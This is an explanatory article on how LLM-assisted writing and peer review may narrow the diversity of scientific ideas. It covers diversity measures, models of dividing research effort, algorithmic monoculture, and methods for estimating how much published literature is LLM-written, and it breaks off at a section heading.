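# AI-assisted writing and reviewing and the diversity of scientific ideas

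## What does diversity of scientific ideas mean, and how is it measured?

The diversity of scientific ideas is how much the questions, hypotheses and methods that researchers pursue differ from one another. It is a property of a collection of ideas, unlike originality, which a single idea can have. Researchers have reason to want some diversity in their field, since nobody knows beforehand which hypothesis will turn out right.

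The subject became more important in practice after late 2022, when chatbots that write fluent prose came into wide use. Scientists now use them to draft papers, review colleagues' papers and look for hypotheses, and many scientists use the same few chatbots. Each scientist's work may improve while work across the field becomes more similar. This growing similarity is called homogenization.

The programs are large language models (LLMs), which write, edit and answer in ordinary language. Developers first train an LLM on large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers then train it further on sample answers and on people's ratings of its own answers. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression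 and thought*, argue that the whole procedure favours frequent patterns and smooths over rare ones. The ratings may narrow the output further. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, point out that people tend to reward answers familiar to them, which is a poor incentive if the task is to propose something new. The output still varies between runs, because the program usually picks its tokens partly at random.

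### Where researchers use LLMs

Researchers use LLMs for reading, ideation (producing candidate ideas such as research questions or hypotheses), code and data analysis, writing, and reviewing. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for scientific requests to ChatGPT in June and July 2026. Reading and learning made up more than 35% of these requests, writing and communication more than 30%, and ideation 7%. In a sample of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, data analysis and modelling made up 42%. The two companies' figures cover different products, so the shares are not directly comparable. A use with a small share can still have a large influence, because one request at the start of a project can determine what the next hundred are about.

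Reviewers' most common use of AI is writing their reports, according to a survey of roughly 1,600 researchers by the publisher Frontiers, summarized in NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026). This can range from refining one's own prose or summarizing the submission to having the LLM write the entire review, all uses listed by the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR, 2026). LLM use in papers varies as widely. LLM-assisted text is text that a person wrote with some help from an LLM, anything from polishing to drafting. In LLM-generated text, all or almost all of the wording comes from the LLM.

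### Peer review at a machine learning conference

Much of the evidence on reviewing comes from machine learning, where conferences review full papers, as journals do in other fields. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 24,661 submissions in 2026 and accepted 26.6% of them. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, count 17,886 reviewers on the conference's committee, under 1,728 area chairs, 251 senior area chairs and four program chairs. Many of the reviewers had submitted papers themselves, and the conference required them to review in return.

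An area chair oversees a batch of papers. ICML told its area chairs to check that each paper had four qualified reviewers and make sure at least three good reviews came in. On ICML's review form, reviewers summarize the paper, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and rate its soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4. They also give an overall recommendation from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. The authors reply, and the reviewers may change their minds. The area chair then writes a meta-review recommending acceptance or rejection, which should rest on the reviewers' arguments and not only on the average score. Senior area chairs go over the borderline papers and help the program chairs make the final decisions.

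When measuring the diversity of ideas in peer review, the criticisms matter more than the scores. A sample review in ICLR's reviewer guide faults a reinforcement learning paper because no experiment shows that the problem it sets out to solve exists, and because it compares several methods at a single step size, which may happen to suit the new one. A second reviewer is useful for finding different problems. If all four reviewers raise the same two, the area chair learns roughly as much as from one review.

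### Four things that can converge

Homogenization can affect the wording of papers, the criticisms reviewers raise, the hypotheses people propose, or the topics a field studies. Sourati and colleagues make a related distinction between language, perspective and reasoning. People often treat evidence of one kind of homogenization as evidence of another, usually by inferring similar ideas from similar wording, but this inference is unreliable.

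In an invented example, two laboratories study why honeybee colonies die over the winter, and both have the same LLM polish their abstracts. Both abstracts come back with the same opening phrase, rhythm and closing promise of "actionable insights". One laboratory blames a mite, while the other blames insecticides and argues that the mite is harmless. Their wording has converged (lexical convergence), but their hypotheses are opposed. If both laboratories had blamed the mite in their own, quite different prose, their hypotheses would have matched but their wording would not have.

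Criticisms can become less diverse even when hypotheses do not. Suppose the reviewers of both papers complain only that the sample of hives is small, and nobody asks whether the hives were already sick in the autumn. The hypotheses still differ as much as before, but the reviewers miss a whole class of error. The range of topics can also narrow while the number of hypotheses grows. If every laboratory that studied wild bumblebees switches to honeybees, the field may end up with more hypotheses than ever about honeybees and none about bumblebees.

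Each level therefore needs its own evidence. For reviews, one measure is critique overlap, the number of problems two reviews share divided by the number in the review that raises fewer. For topics, one measure is knowledge extent, the distance from the centre of a sample of papers to its farthest member on a map that places papers by meaning. Four measures are common for sets of ideas.

### Measuring the spread of five ideas

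Suppose five researchers each write down one explanation for the dead colonies:

1. Insecticide from treated seed disorients foraging bees.
2. Foragers fail to find their way home because of insecticide on seeds.
3. Fungicide residue in pollen weakens the larvae.
4. Mites spread a virus through the hive.
5. Single-crop farmland leaves bees with too poor a diet.

**The number of distinct ideas** is the simplest measure. Someone decides which ideas are the same, then counts the distinct ones. In the example, the second idea restates the first, so the count is 4. A judge who treats all farm chemicals as one idea gets 3, and there is no neutral way to choose between the two counts. The measure also ignores how many researchers work on each idea. The count would be 4 whether 97 of 100 researchers worked on mites and one on each of the three rival explanations, or 25 worked on each of the four.

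**Normalized entropy** is a measure of crowding. Sort the ideas into $K$ categories, let $p_i$ be the share that falls into category $i$, and compute

$$H_{\text{norm}} = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i .$$

The score is 1 if every category holds the same share of ideas and 0 if one category holds them all. With the categories chemicals, disease, food and weather, the shares are 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, and the score is 0.69. Without the empty weather category, the same five ideas score 0.86, so a score means little without its list of categories. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, sorted the ideas of 11,683 published papers by which of seven kinds of gap each set out to fill. The papers scored 0.926, which is close to even. Differences within a category do not affect the score. If a new hypothesis about herbicides replaced the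 duplicate insecticide idea, the four-category score would still be 0.69.

The other two measures need no categories. They start from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers representing a text, and a model computes it in such a way that texts with similar meaning lie close together. The closeness score for two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

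which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated.

**Mean pairwise cosine similarity** is the average of this score over all pairs, and a lower value means more diversity. Suppose the two insecticide ideas score 1 with each other, the fungicide idea scores 0.5 with each of them, and the other seven pairs score 0. The mean over the ten pairs is 2/10, or 0.20. Real values tend to be much higher because the ideas in a real set share a topic. When Bisht and colleagues had twelve LLMs propose extensions of published materials-science papers, the mean similarity was 0.64 between outputs from different companies' models and 0.72 between repeated outputs from one model.

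An average doesn't show how similarity is distributed across pairs of ideas. Five ideas that all resembled each other slightly, at 0.2 for every pair, would also have a mean of 0.20, even though the set contains no duplicates.

**The effective number of ideas**, or Vendi score, tells the two sets apart. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, took the notion from ecology, where a forest with ten tree species, one of which makes up nearly all the trees, counts as having an effective number of species not far above one. For $n$ ideas, write all the similarities into an $n \times n$ table, divide it by $n$, and find the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the result. These are weights that add up to 1, one for each independent direction in which the ideas vary. The score is

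$$VS = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big).$$

The score equals $n$, the number of ideas, if they have nothing in common and 1 if they are all the same. In the bee example, the mite and diet ideas each get a weight of 0.2. The three chemical ideas together have a weight of 0.6, with 0.47 for what they share and 0.13 for the contrast between insecticide and fungicide; the duplicate adds a direction of weight zero. This gives a score of 3.5, compared with 4.7 for the set in which every pair has a similarity of 0.2.

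The Vendi score also increases with evenness, so deleting the duplicate raises it from 3.5 to 3.7 even though the list still contains the same distinct ideas. A field that replicates its results will therefore look narrower on this measure than one that never does. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of scores that differ in how much weight they give rare items. At the extreme where only the largest eigenvalue counts, the five bee ideas score 2.1.

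Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 such measures on real text in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They built collections of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, varying one property at a time: the number of topics, how evenly the sentences fell across topics, or how far apart the topics were. They then checked whether each measure ranked the collections correctly. The mean pairwise measure, the most popular one, did so badly that they advise against using it. The Vendi score did better, with an average rank correlation of 0.77 with the true order, and a less common measure called graph entropy reached 0.88. No measure responded to only one of these properties. The test used single sentences, so it is unclear how well the ranking carries over to abstracts or whole papers.

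The most serious weakness of the last two measures comes from the embeddings they use, which represent a text's style as well as its ideas. If one LLM polished all five sentences about bees without changing any hypothesis, the shared style could move every similarity three-tenths of the way towards 1, so that 0 becomes 0.3 and 0.5 becomes 0.65.

| Measure | Five ideas as written | Same ideas after polishing |
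|---|---|---|
| Distinct ideas | 4 | 4 |
| Normalized entropy (four categories) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Mean pairwise cosine similarity | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Effective number (Vendi score) | 3.5 | 3.1 |

Mean similarity has more than doubled and the effective number has dropped, even though the ideas about bees have not changed. The three-tenths figure is hypothetical, and the true figure depends on the embedding model. Su and colleagues found that the mean pairwise measure detected evenness poorly with one model built to capture meaning and well with another. So a rise in similarity among LLM-assisted abstracts is not, by itself, evidence that the ideas in them have converged. A better comparison holds the style fixed. Chen and colleagues, for example, had an LLM rewrite the idea of every published paper as a motivation and a method, the same format they requested when asking models for ideas, and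 then compared categories instead of embeddings.

### Why better ideas can make a narrower set

Now suppose a panel scores the five bee ideas 4, 4, 5, 8 and 6 out of 10, with the mite idea getting the 8. The mean is 5.4. All five researchers then ask the same LLM for advice, and each accepts its suggestion of the mite idea. The mean rises to 8, and four of the five researchers have a better idea than before. But the effective number of ideas falls from 3.5 to 1, and the best score is still 8. If the panel is wrong about the mite, none of the five is working on anything else.

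A quality score rates each idea on its own, while a diversity score measures only how the ideas relate to one another, so a set of ideas can score high on one and low on the other. Five strings of random words, for example, would be very diverse but worthless as ideas. Friedman and Dieng therefore recommend using the Vendi score alongside a measure of quality. In practice, diversity and quality often trade off, and Sourati and colleagues note that methods for making LLM output more novel tend to make it less coherent.

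Studies that ask experts to rate ideas one by one cannot detect a narrowing in the range of ideas, however careful the raters are. Chen and colleagues make this point about LLM ideation, where a single idea may look novel and feasible while the whole batch repeats a few approaches. Peer review has the same limitation. Reviewers using ICML's form rate each paper's originality against earlier work, and ICLR excuses authors from comparing their paper with anything published in the two months before the deadline. This is fair to authors, but it means that five groups can submit the same idea in the same week and all truthfully call it new.

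## Why would a field want its members to think differently?

It is sensible for a researcher to work on the most promising hypothesis, but if everyone in the field does so, nobody will find out whether a less promising one was right. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, illustrates this with an invented history in which chemists in 1787 must choose between the old phlogiston theory of burning and Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry. The evidence favours phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49 until noon on 23 April, when an experiment by Lavoisier reverses the figures. If all the chemists follow the evidence, they all work on phlogiston that morning and all switch to the new chemistry once they hear the news. No chemist has made a mistake, but with the theories so close, the field would have done better to keep some people on each.

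A field can benefit from pursuing several theories even when the evidence strongly favors one. In the 1920s and 1930s, apparently rigorous calculations showed that no available force could move a continent. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, and geologists now accept that continents move. Kitcher thinks that du Toit's choice may have been unreasonable but that it still benefited geology. Researchers can work on a theory without believing it, but working on one they think is probably false makes sense only if colleagues are working on its rival.

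### Splitting six researchers between two methods

Kitcher's main model is about the choice of methods. In his example, hypothetical chemists want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or build toy models and guess. Crystallography is more likely to work, so they all use it, and they still haven't found the structure.

Suppose there are six researchers and two rival methods, only one of which can solve the problem. The favourite has a 0.6 chance of being the right one and the rival has a 0.4 chance. Each researcher on the right method has an even chance of cracking the problem, independently of the others. If $n$ of them work on the favourite, the chance that somebody succeeds is

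$$0.6\,(1-0.5^{\,n}) + 0.4\,(1-0.5^{\,6-n}).$$

| On the favourite | On the rival | Chance that somebody succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 59.1% |
| 5 | 1 | 78.1% |
| 4 | 2 | 86.3% |
| 3 | 3 | 87.5% |
| 2 | 4 | 82.5% |

Most of the gain comes from the first person to leave the favourite. A sixth researcher on the favourite adds only 0.9 percentage points to the chance of solving the problem, because if the method is right, the other five have probably solved it already. The same person would add 20 points by working on the rival. With these numbers, having at least one researcher on the rival gives a better chance of success unless the favourite is more than about 97% certain to be right.

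The result depends on how quickly a method's yield rises as more people work on it. Kitcher also considers methods that yield little until a critical mass of people work on them. If the whole field is too small to get the most out of even one such method, dividing its members among several wastes their time, and they should all work on the most promising one. Diversity is therefore more likely to help a large field with cheap experiments than a small one that needs big teams.

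### How competition for credit spreads researchers out

Somebody still has to choose the method that is less likely to work. Kitcher suggests that ambition can lead researchers to choose it when a concern for truth does not. Suppose there is a prize for the solution, and everyone on the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. If all six researchers are on the more promising method, each has a 9.8% chance of the prize, while the first to move to the other method would have a 20% chance. A second would also gain by moving, going from 11.6% to 15%, but a third would lose, going from 14.1% to 11.7%. The group therefore settles with four on the more promising method and two on the other, which gives it an 86.3% chance of solving the problem, close to the best possible.

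The priority rule in science is roughly this kind of prize. The first person to make a discovery gets the credit, and the runners-up get little or none. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explains the rule as a way to distribute researchers among research programmes. The rule suits problems where a second success adds little for society, as when two laboratories find the same structure.

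Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, argues that the rule discourages replication, since nobody gets much credit for confirming somebody else's result. Zollman, a philosopher who models scientific communities, has questioned whether researchers need the prize at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* reports his objection that people who purely want the truth should be happy for anyone to find it, so they would take up the neglected method anyway. Kitcher's truth-seekers all choose the favoured method only because each wants to find the truth personally.

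Large fields can also get stuck on one method. If an alternative needs many people to work, a scientist who switches to it alone achieves nothing and so has no reason to switch. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once.

For the prize to spread researchers across programmes, they must also judge the odds reasonably well. Suppose they all consult one source, which convinces them that the favourite has a 90% chance rather than 60%. A researcher thinking of switching would now see a 14.8% chance of the prize by staying and a 5% chance by leaving, and would stay. Any shared estimate above about 75% keeps all six on the favourite, which returns their real chance of success to 59%. *Herding and the quest for credit* (Strevens, 2013) examines how a programme can attract far more researchers than it should despite the priority rule. Competition for credit can reduce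 a shared bias towards one programme without removing it.

### When researchers share results too quickly

Researchers can also lose a good idea by keeping each other well informed. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) gives an example in which four medical researchers consider a new treatment that is in fact better than the old one. They put the chance that it is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two who think it is probably better test it, and the other two work on the old treatment. Doctors understand the old treatment so well that further work on it cannot reveal anything about the new one.

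By bad luck, both tests come out slightly against the new treatment. Each such result has probability 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so two in a row would occur 16% of the time even when the treatment is better. When all four researchers pool these results, their estimates drop to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. They all now think the new treatment is probably worse, so nobody tests it again and the group never discovers its error. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have been 0.56 and she would have run another test.

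Zollman then simulated larger groups that differed in who could see whose results, running each arrangement 10,000 times. Groups in which each researcher saw results from only two neighbours settled on the better treatment more often than groups in which everyone saw everything, but they took much longer. Groups with one researcher connected to all the others fell between the two. Among all possible networks of six researchers, the share of possible connections in use was the best single predictor of failure. After disappointing results, about four times as many researchers changed treatment in the fully connected group as in the most reliable one.

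Transient diversity protects the sparse group. This is a period in which some people keep trying an option that others have given up. A chatbot that everyone consults could shorten that period by relaying the same early results to the whole field. This suggestion goes beyond Zollman's model, in which researchers learn from one another's experiments and have no adviser.

### Why four opinions can be worth less than four

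Diversity also matters when people judge finished work, because their agreement is strong evidence only if they could have been wrong independently of each other. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if each member of a group is more than 50% likely to be right, and they judge independently, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. Three independent judges who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 78% of the time. If all three copy the same source, the majority is right only as often as that source.

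Even people who reason carefully may copy others. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, describes people who each draw three marbles from a bag in private and then announce in turn whether they think it holds more red or more blue. Suppose you have drawn two blue and one red, but the three people before you have all said red. It makes sense for you to say red too. If everyone after you reasons the same way, the group never learns of the private evidence for blue. Groups in laboratory experiments mostly behave as this theory predicts, although some individuals announce the color their own marbles favor, which helps the people after them.

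For reviewers who score a paper, a standard result in statistics measures the loss. Treat each score as the paper's true quality plus an error. Let the errors of $n$ reviewers be equally large on average, and let every pair of errors have correlation $r$, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average error is then $(1+(n-1)r)/n$ times that of a single reviewer. For $m$ independent reviewers it would be $1/m$ times. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reviewers:

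$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}.$$

Four reviewers count as 2.5 independent ones at $r = 0.2$ and as 1.6 at $r = 0.5$. A conference that doubled its reviewers from four to eight at $r = 0.5$ would gain little, because eight count as only 1.8 and no number of them counts as more than two.

In this formula, $r$ is the correlation between reviewers' errors. Two reviewers who both give an excellent paper top marks agree without error, so researchers studying how closely AI reviewers agree need an independent standard of quality to estimate $r$. The formula also applies only to averaged scores, and a single reviewer who spots a fatal flaw can be more useful than any average.

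*The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (Duede and Evans, 2024) applies the same reasoning to whole fields. Scientists who share data, methods and collaborators understand and trust one another's work better, which science needs. But the more they share, the less their agreement adds to the value of their collective certainty.

### Good advice that leaves the group worse off

Even an accurate adviser may not solve the problem, as Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare*. A monoculture here is a state in which many people rely on the same tool and so share its errors and blind spots. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, summarize the result as showing that relying on common algorithmic advice can benefit each individual while reducing the welfare of the group.

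Suppose that each of the six researchers, working alone, picks the right method 60% of the time, that their mistakes are independent, and that an LLM picks the right method 70% of the time. Following the LLM raises a researcher's own chance of solving the problem from 30% to 35%, so each of them does better by following it. But the chance that at least one of them succeeds falls from 88% if none follows it to 69% if all do, because whenever the LLM is wrong, all six use the wrong method. The LLM would have to be right about 90% of the time for the group to do equally well either way.

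Thejaswi and colleagues find a similar conflict in a mathematical model of writing style, which covers wording but not ideas. Authors in the model gain clarity by conforming to a shared LLM's style, but they may conform more than is good for the group because none of them considers how a distinctive style benefits others.

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn that AI could lead to "monocultures of knowing", in which the questions and methods that suit AI crowd out the rest, and that researchers may not notice what they are missing. O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization*, discuss two of the roles for AI that Messeri and Crockett describe. As an "Oracle", AI summarizes the literature, and scientists may wrongly believe that its summaries are complete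 and have no standpoint. As a "Quant", it finds patterns in data too complex for people, who may then overestimate how well they understand the causes. Van Noorden and Perkel surveyed 1,600 researchers in 2023, and 69% agreed that AI may lead science to rely too much on pattern recognition without understanding.

### A simulated field with an AI adviser

O'Brien and colleagues modeled the two roles in an agent-based model, a computer simulation of many individuals who follow simple rules. Each of 100 simulated researchers has a string of 20 zeros and ones that represents their beliefs, tools and practices. Each of the roughly one million possible strings has a score for how well that way of doing research works, and the researchers search for strings with high scores.

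The scores form what biologists call an NK landscape, where $N$ is the number of digits (20) and $K$ is the number of other digits that affect what each one contributes (5). The digits interact in the way that laboratory methods can, where a new microscope might be useless to a laboratory that has not also changed how it prepares samples. If the score is pictured as height, these interactions make the landscape rugged, with many separate peaks, and someone who only walks uphill can get stuck on a low one.

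In about a quarter of rounds, a researcher uses social learning, copying the best-scoring colleague in their network if that colleague is doing better. Otherwise the researcher explores by changing one digit at random to see whether the score improves. O'Brien and colleagues extended a 2007 model by Lazer and Friedman, who had found that frequent copying helps a group early on and hurts it later.

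The new element is an AI that advises on the last four digits. When the shared version acts as an Oracle, it picks one of the ten best researchers at random and passes on that person's last four digits. When it acts as a Quant, it always uses the single best researcher. The personalized version tries all 16 combinations of the four digits with the user's other 16 digits and reports the best. Users accept advice only if it improves their score. Oracle queries replace some copying, and Quant queries replace some exploration.

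O'Brien and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each setting. They compared a field without AI, one where everyone had the shared AI, one where everyone had the personalized AI, and one where a random half had the personalized AI. The table shows which field had the best long-run average score.

| Role of the AI | Queries at 25% of opportunities | Queries at 75% of opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle (replaces copying) | Everyone has personalized AI | Half have personalized AI |
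| Quant (replaces exploration) | Everyone has personalized AI, by a small margin | Half have personalized AI |

Researchers who used the shared Oracle did well in the early rounds but then converged on an inferior solution. O'Brien and colleagues measured diversity as the proportion of digits on which two researchers differ, which starts at one half on average. Diversity fell faster with the shared AI than with no AI, and faster still when researchers consulted the AI more often. When they consulted the personalized AI infrequently, diversity stayed about as high as it did with no AI.

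Personalization therefore had mixed results. It prevented the early loss of diversity when people used it sparingly. When everyone used it heavily, they settled too early on a mediocre solution, and in the Quant role they ended up behind the field with no AI. The half-and-half field did better because the AI users made large gains early and the others kept exploring.

Part of this result follows from how the simulation works. In the Quant role, each query takes a round the researcher could have used to explore. Late in the simulation the AI rarely has useful advice, so heavy users waste most of their turns. A real query takes minutes and an experiment may take months, so this part of the result may not carry over to real research. The Oracle results are better evidence about diversity, because there the queries replace copying. But the shared AI only passes on what successful researchers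 are already doing, whereas a real LLM can propose something none of them has tried. The personalized AI also always identifies the best of its 16 options, and real advice can't be expected to be that reliable.

Whether querying the AI helps also depends on the landscape. When O'Brien and colleagues made the landscape much more rugged by raising $K$ from 5 to 10, frequent queries to the personalized AI became beneficial, but nobody knows which value of $K$ describes immunology.

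### When diversity is not worth its cost

The most famous result in favour of diversity is also one of the most disputed. Hong and Page (2004) placed simulated problem-solvers on a ring of numbered locations, each with a value. A solver has a few step sizes, such as 3, 7 and 10, and moves ahead by one of them whenever that leads to a better location. Groups of randomly chosen solvers tended to beat groups of the best individual solvers, because the best had similar step sizes and so added little to one another. This result became known by the slogan "diversity trumps ability". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics have objected that the model is too simple to support such a complicated conclusion, that it lacks crucial features, or that it does not show what Hong and Page claim. One simplification is that every solver can see at once whether a new location is better,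 whereas researchers argue for years about whether a new approach is better.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's kind of model with different settings and found that the advantage of sharing less depends on how hard the problem is. If the new treatment is much better than the old one, a few tests will show it, and withholding results only causes delay. In his 2025 review, Zollman agrees that diversity has little value on easy problems. On hard ones, he finds a benefit across different kinds of models, and in several experiments people who saw less of one another's work sometimes found better solutions as a group. The general claim that diversity helps with hard problems is therefore better supported than any particular figure from a simulation.

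Methods of preserving diversity can have drawbacks. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, point out that they can stop a field from agreeing promptly on a theory that works, and Zollman adds that some tend to split a community into hostile camps. In a 2010 paper quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, Zollman found that limiting what researchers hear and giving them extreme initial opinions can each help, but doing both leaves the group worse off than doing either alone. Sourati and colleagues, who worry about homogenization, accept that too much diversity makes it harder for people to coordinate and understand one another.

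A milder way to keep variety is to change whom people copy. *Better than Best* (Wu, 2023) found that researchers on an NK landscape do better as a group if each copies a colleague who is ahead of them, but not always the one furthest ahead. They still learn from each other, but they don't all end up in the same place at once.

Urgency can also justify putting everyone on one theory. Kitcher gives a condition for this in a second model, in which two theories have probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$ of being true. If everyone works on the true theory, the field gains $u_1$, and if everyone works on the false one, it loses $u_1$. Splitting the field gains a smaller amount $u_2$ if it settles the question and nothing if it doesn't. With probability $p$, the true theory overcomes its current problems when it gets a fair share of the researchers. Splitting is then better when

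$$p\,u_2 > (q_1 - q_2)\,u_1 .$$

Suppose $u_1$ is 100, $u_2$ is 60 and $p$ is 0.7, so the left side is 42. If the odds are 0.6 to 0.4, the right side is 20 and the field should split. If the odds are 0.8 to 0.2, the right side is 60 and everyone should work on the favourite. A field that would gain much more by acting on an answer now than later can reasonably tolerate less diversity.

### Telling harmful narrowing from justified consensus

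Modern chemists all reject phlogiston, and this does chemistry no harm. Agreement on a correct answer frees people to work on something else. A fall in diversity is therefore not by itself evidence of harm, however well it is measured. Zollman's simulations end either when everyone has abandoned the better treatment or when everyone is more than 99.99% sure that it is better. Everyone ends up doing the same thing in both cases, so a diversity score taken at the end would be identical. Likewise, a measured narrowing of a field's topics does not show whether the field has settled on a right answer or a wrong one.

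The history of the rejected idea is more informative. Kitcher regards a dispute as settled when one theory has overcome its problems and the other has failed to, even though enough people worked on it. Suppose the honeybee laboratories all come to blame the mite. Their consensus is justified if they dropped the insecticide hypothesis after large field trials found the same winter losses with and without treated seed. But if they dropped it without new trials, in the two years after they all began asking the same LLM for research ideas, there is reason to suspect that the LLM led them to agree.

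Timing alone cannot show whether the evidence or the LLM produced the agreement, because other things change over two years. A stronger test would give laboratories the same evidence but let only a randomly chosen subset consult the LLM before ranking the hypotheses. If both groups favour the mite to the same degree, the evidence probably convinced them. If only the LLM users converge, their agreement counts for little more than a single opinion. That opinion could still be correct, so it would also help to include questions whose answers came out later and check whether the LLM users were wrong about the same ones.

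Testing neglected hypotheses would give the most direct evidence of harm. In the example with six researchers, crowding was harmful because one more person on the rival method added 20 percentage points, while one more on the favourite added less than one. A funding agency could look for such a gap by supporting a random selection of unfashionable projects alongside fashionable ones of similar cost. The field would have narrowed too far if the unfashionable projects produced at least as many results that held up. If nearly all of them failed after a fair attempt, researchers would have been right to leave those ideas alone.

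## How much of the scientific literature and its peer review is written with LLMs, and how is that known?

LLMs can make a field's work more alike only if many of its researchers use them, and very few researchers disclose this use in their papers. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, searched the full text of astronomy papers from 2025 and found a statement of LLM use in 0.81% of them. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, read 200 computer science papers from February 2024 and found two such statements. Both groups also estimated LLM use from the wording of the papers, and their estimates were many times higher than the disclosed shares.

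Researchers estimate LLM use by counting words that LLMs overuse, by treating a collection of texts as a mixture of human and LLM writing and estimating the proportions, or by running every document through a classifier.

### Counting surplus words

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) borrowed its method from studies of excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers calculated the share of abstracts containing each word in each year, using 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They then extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 linearly to 2024 and compared this forecast with the actual share. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as forecast.

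Kobak and colleagues attribute the surplus words of 2024 to LLMs because almost all of them were matters of style, such as "crucial" and "showcasing", and two thirds were verbs. Words can also surge because researchers are writing more about a subject, as "ebola" did in 2015 and "coronavirus" in 2020, but a new disease or technique would not lead biologists of every kind to write "showcasing".

*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) uses the word "these" to illustrate how word frequencies can give a lower bound on LLM use. Of every 100 biomedical abstracts in December 2025, 50 contained "these", while the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33. The 17 extra abstracts give a first lower bound of 17%. This is too low, because some authors who used an LLM would have written "these" anyway. Only the 67 abstracts that would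 have lacked the word could gain it, and 17 of them did, which raises the bound to 25%. Even that is a lower bound, since an LLM can edit an abstract without adding "these".

In general, let $\beta$ be the share of LLM-assisted texts, $p_H$ the share of unassisted texts that contain the word, $p_L$ the share of LLM-assisted texts that contain it, and $q$ the share observed in the whole collection. Then

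$$q = (1-\beta)\,p_H + \beta\,p_L, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta = \frac{q-p_H}{p_L-p_H}.$$

The past trend gives $p_H$, but nobody can observe $p_L$ directly. Setting it to 1, its maximum, gives the smallest possible $\beta$, the 25% above. If LLM-assisted abstracts contained "these" 80% of the time, $\beta$ would be 36%.

A group of words gives a better estimate than a single word. Kobak and colleagues found that the share of abstracts containing at least one of 291 rare surplus words was 13.6 percentage points higher than forecast. A separate group of ten common words gave 13.4 points, so they put LLM use in 2024 abstracts at 13.5% or more. Holzwarth and colleagues looked for a group of words so large that nearly every LLM-assisted text should contain at least one of them. This makes $p_L$ close to 1, so they treat the result as an estimate and not only a lower bound. On simulated data,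 it was within two percentage points of the true value.

### Fitting a blend of human and LLM text

The second method uses the same equation but measures $p_L$. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, developed it for peer reviews, and a largely overlapping team then adapted it to papers. It has four steps:

1. Collect texts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which can be assumed to be human.
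2. Have an LLM write counterparts to them. For reviews, the LLM gets the paper and the conference's instructions to reviewers. For papers, it reduces a human paragraph to an outline and then writes a new paragraph from the outline, so that the content stays nearly the same.
3. Count how often each word occurs in the sentences of each set.
4. Find the proportion of LLM sentences that makes the words in the new texts most probable.

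Suppose step 4 used only the word "pivotal", and that this word occurs in 1% of human sentences, 5% of LLM sentences and 2% of the sentences in this year's papers. The LLM share would then be (2 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 25%. Other words would each give a slightly different share, so step 4 estimates the share that best fits all the words together.

In tests on mixtures with a known LLM share, from 0% to 25%, the estimates for papers were off by less than 3.5 percentage points. Having an LLM proofread the abstracts raised the estimate by only about one point, so the method mostly detects heavier rewriting. The method is weakest at step 2, because nobody knows which prompts and models scientists use. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that two teams who generated their LLM text differently got estimates of 18% and 35% for computer science abstracts in early 2024.

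Saad and Ting use real papers as their sample of LLM-assisted writing instead of generating text. The sample is 392 astronomy papers whose authors disclosed LLM use, nearly always for grammar, clarity or language editing. They also count how often the telltale words occur per word of text, not just whether they occur. This approach assumes that authors who use LLMs without disclosing it use those words as often as authors who disclose. If those who disclose used them twice as often, the estimate for 2025 would rise by 22 points, and if half as often, it would fall by 4.

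### Labelling single documents

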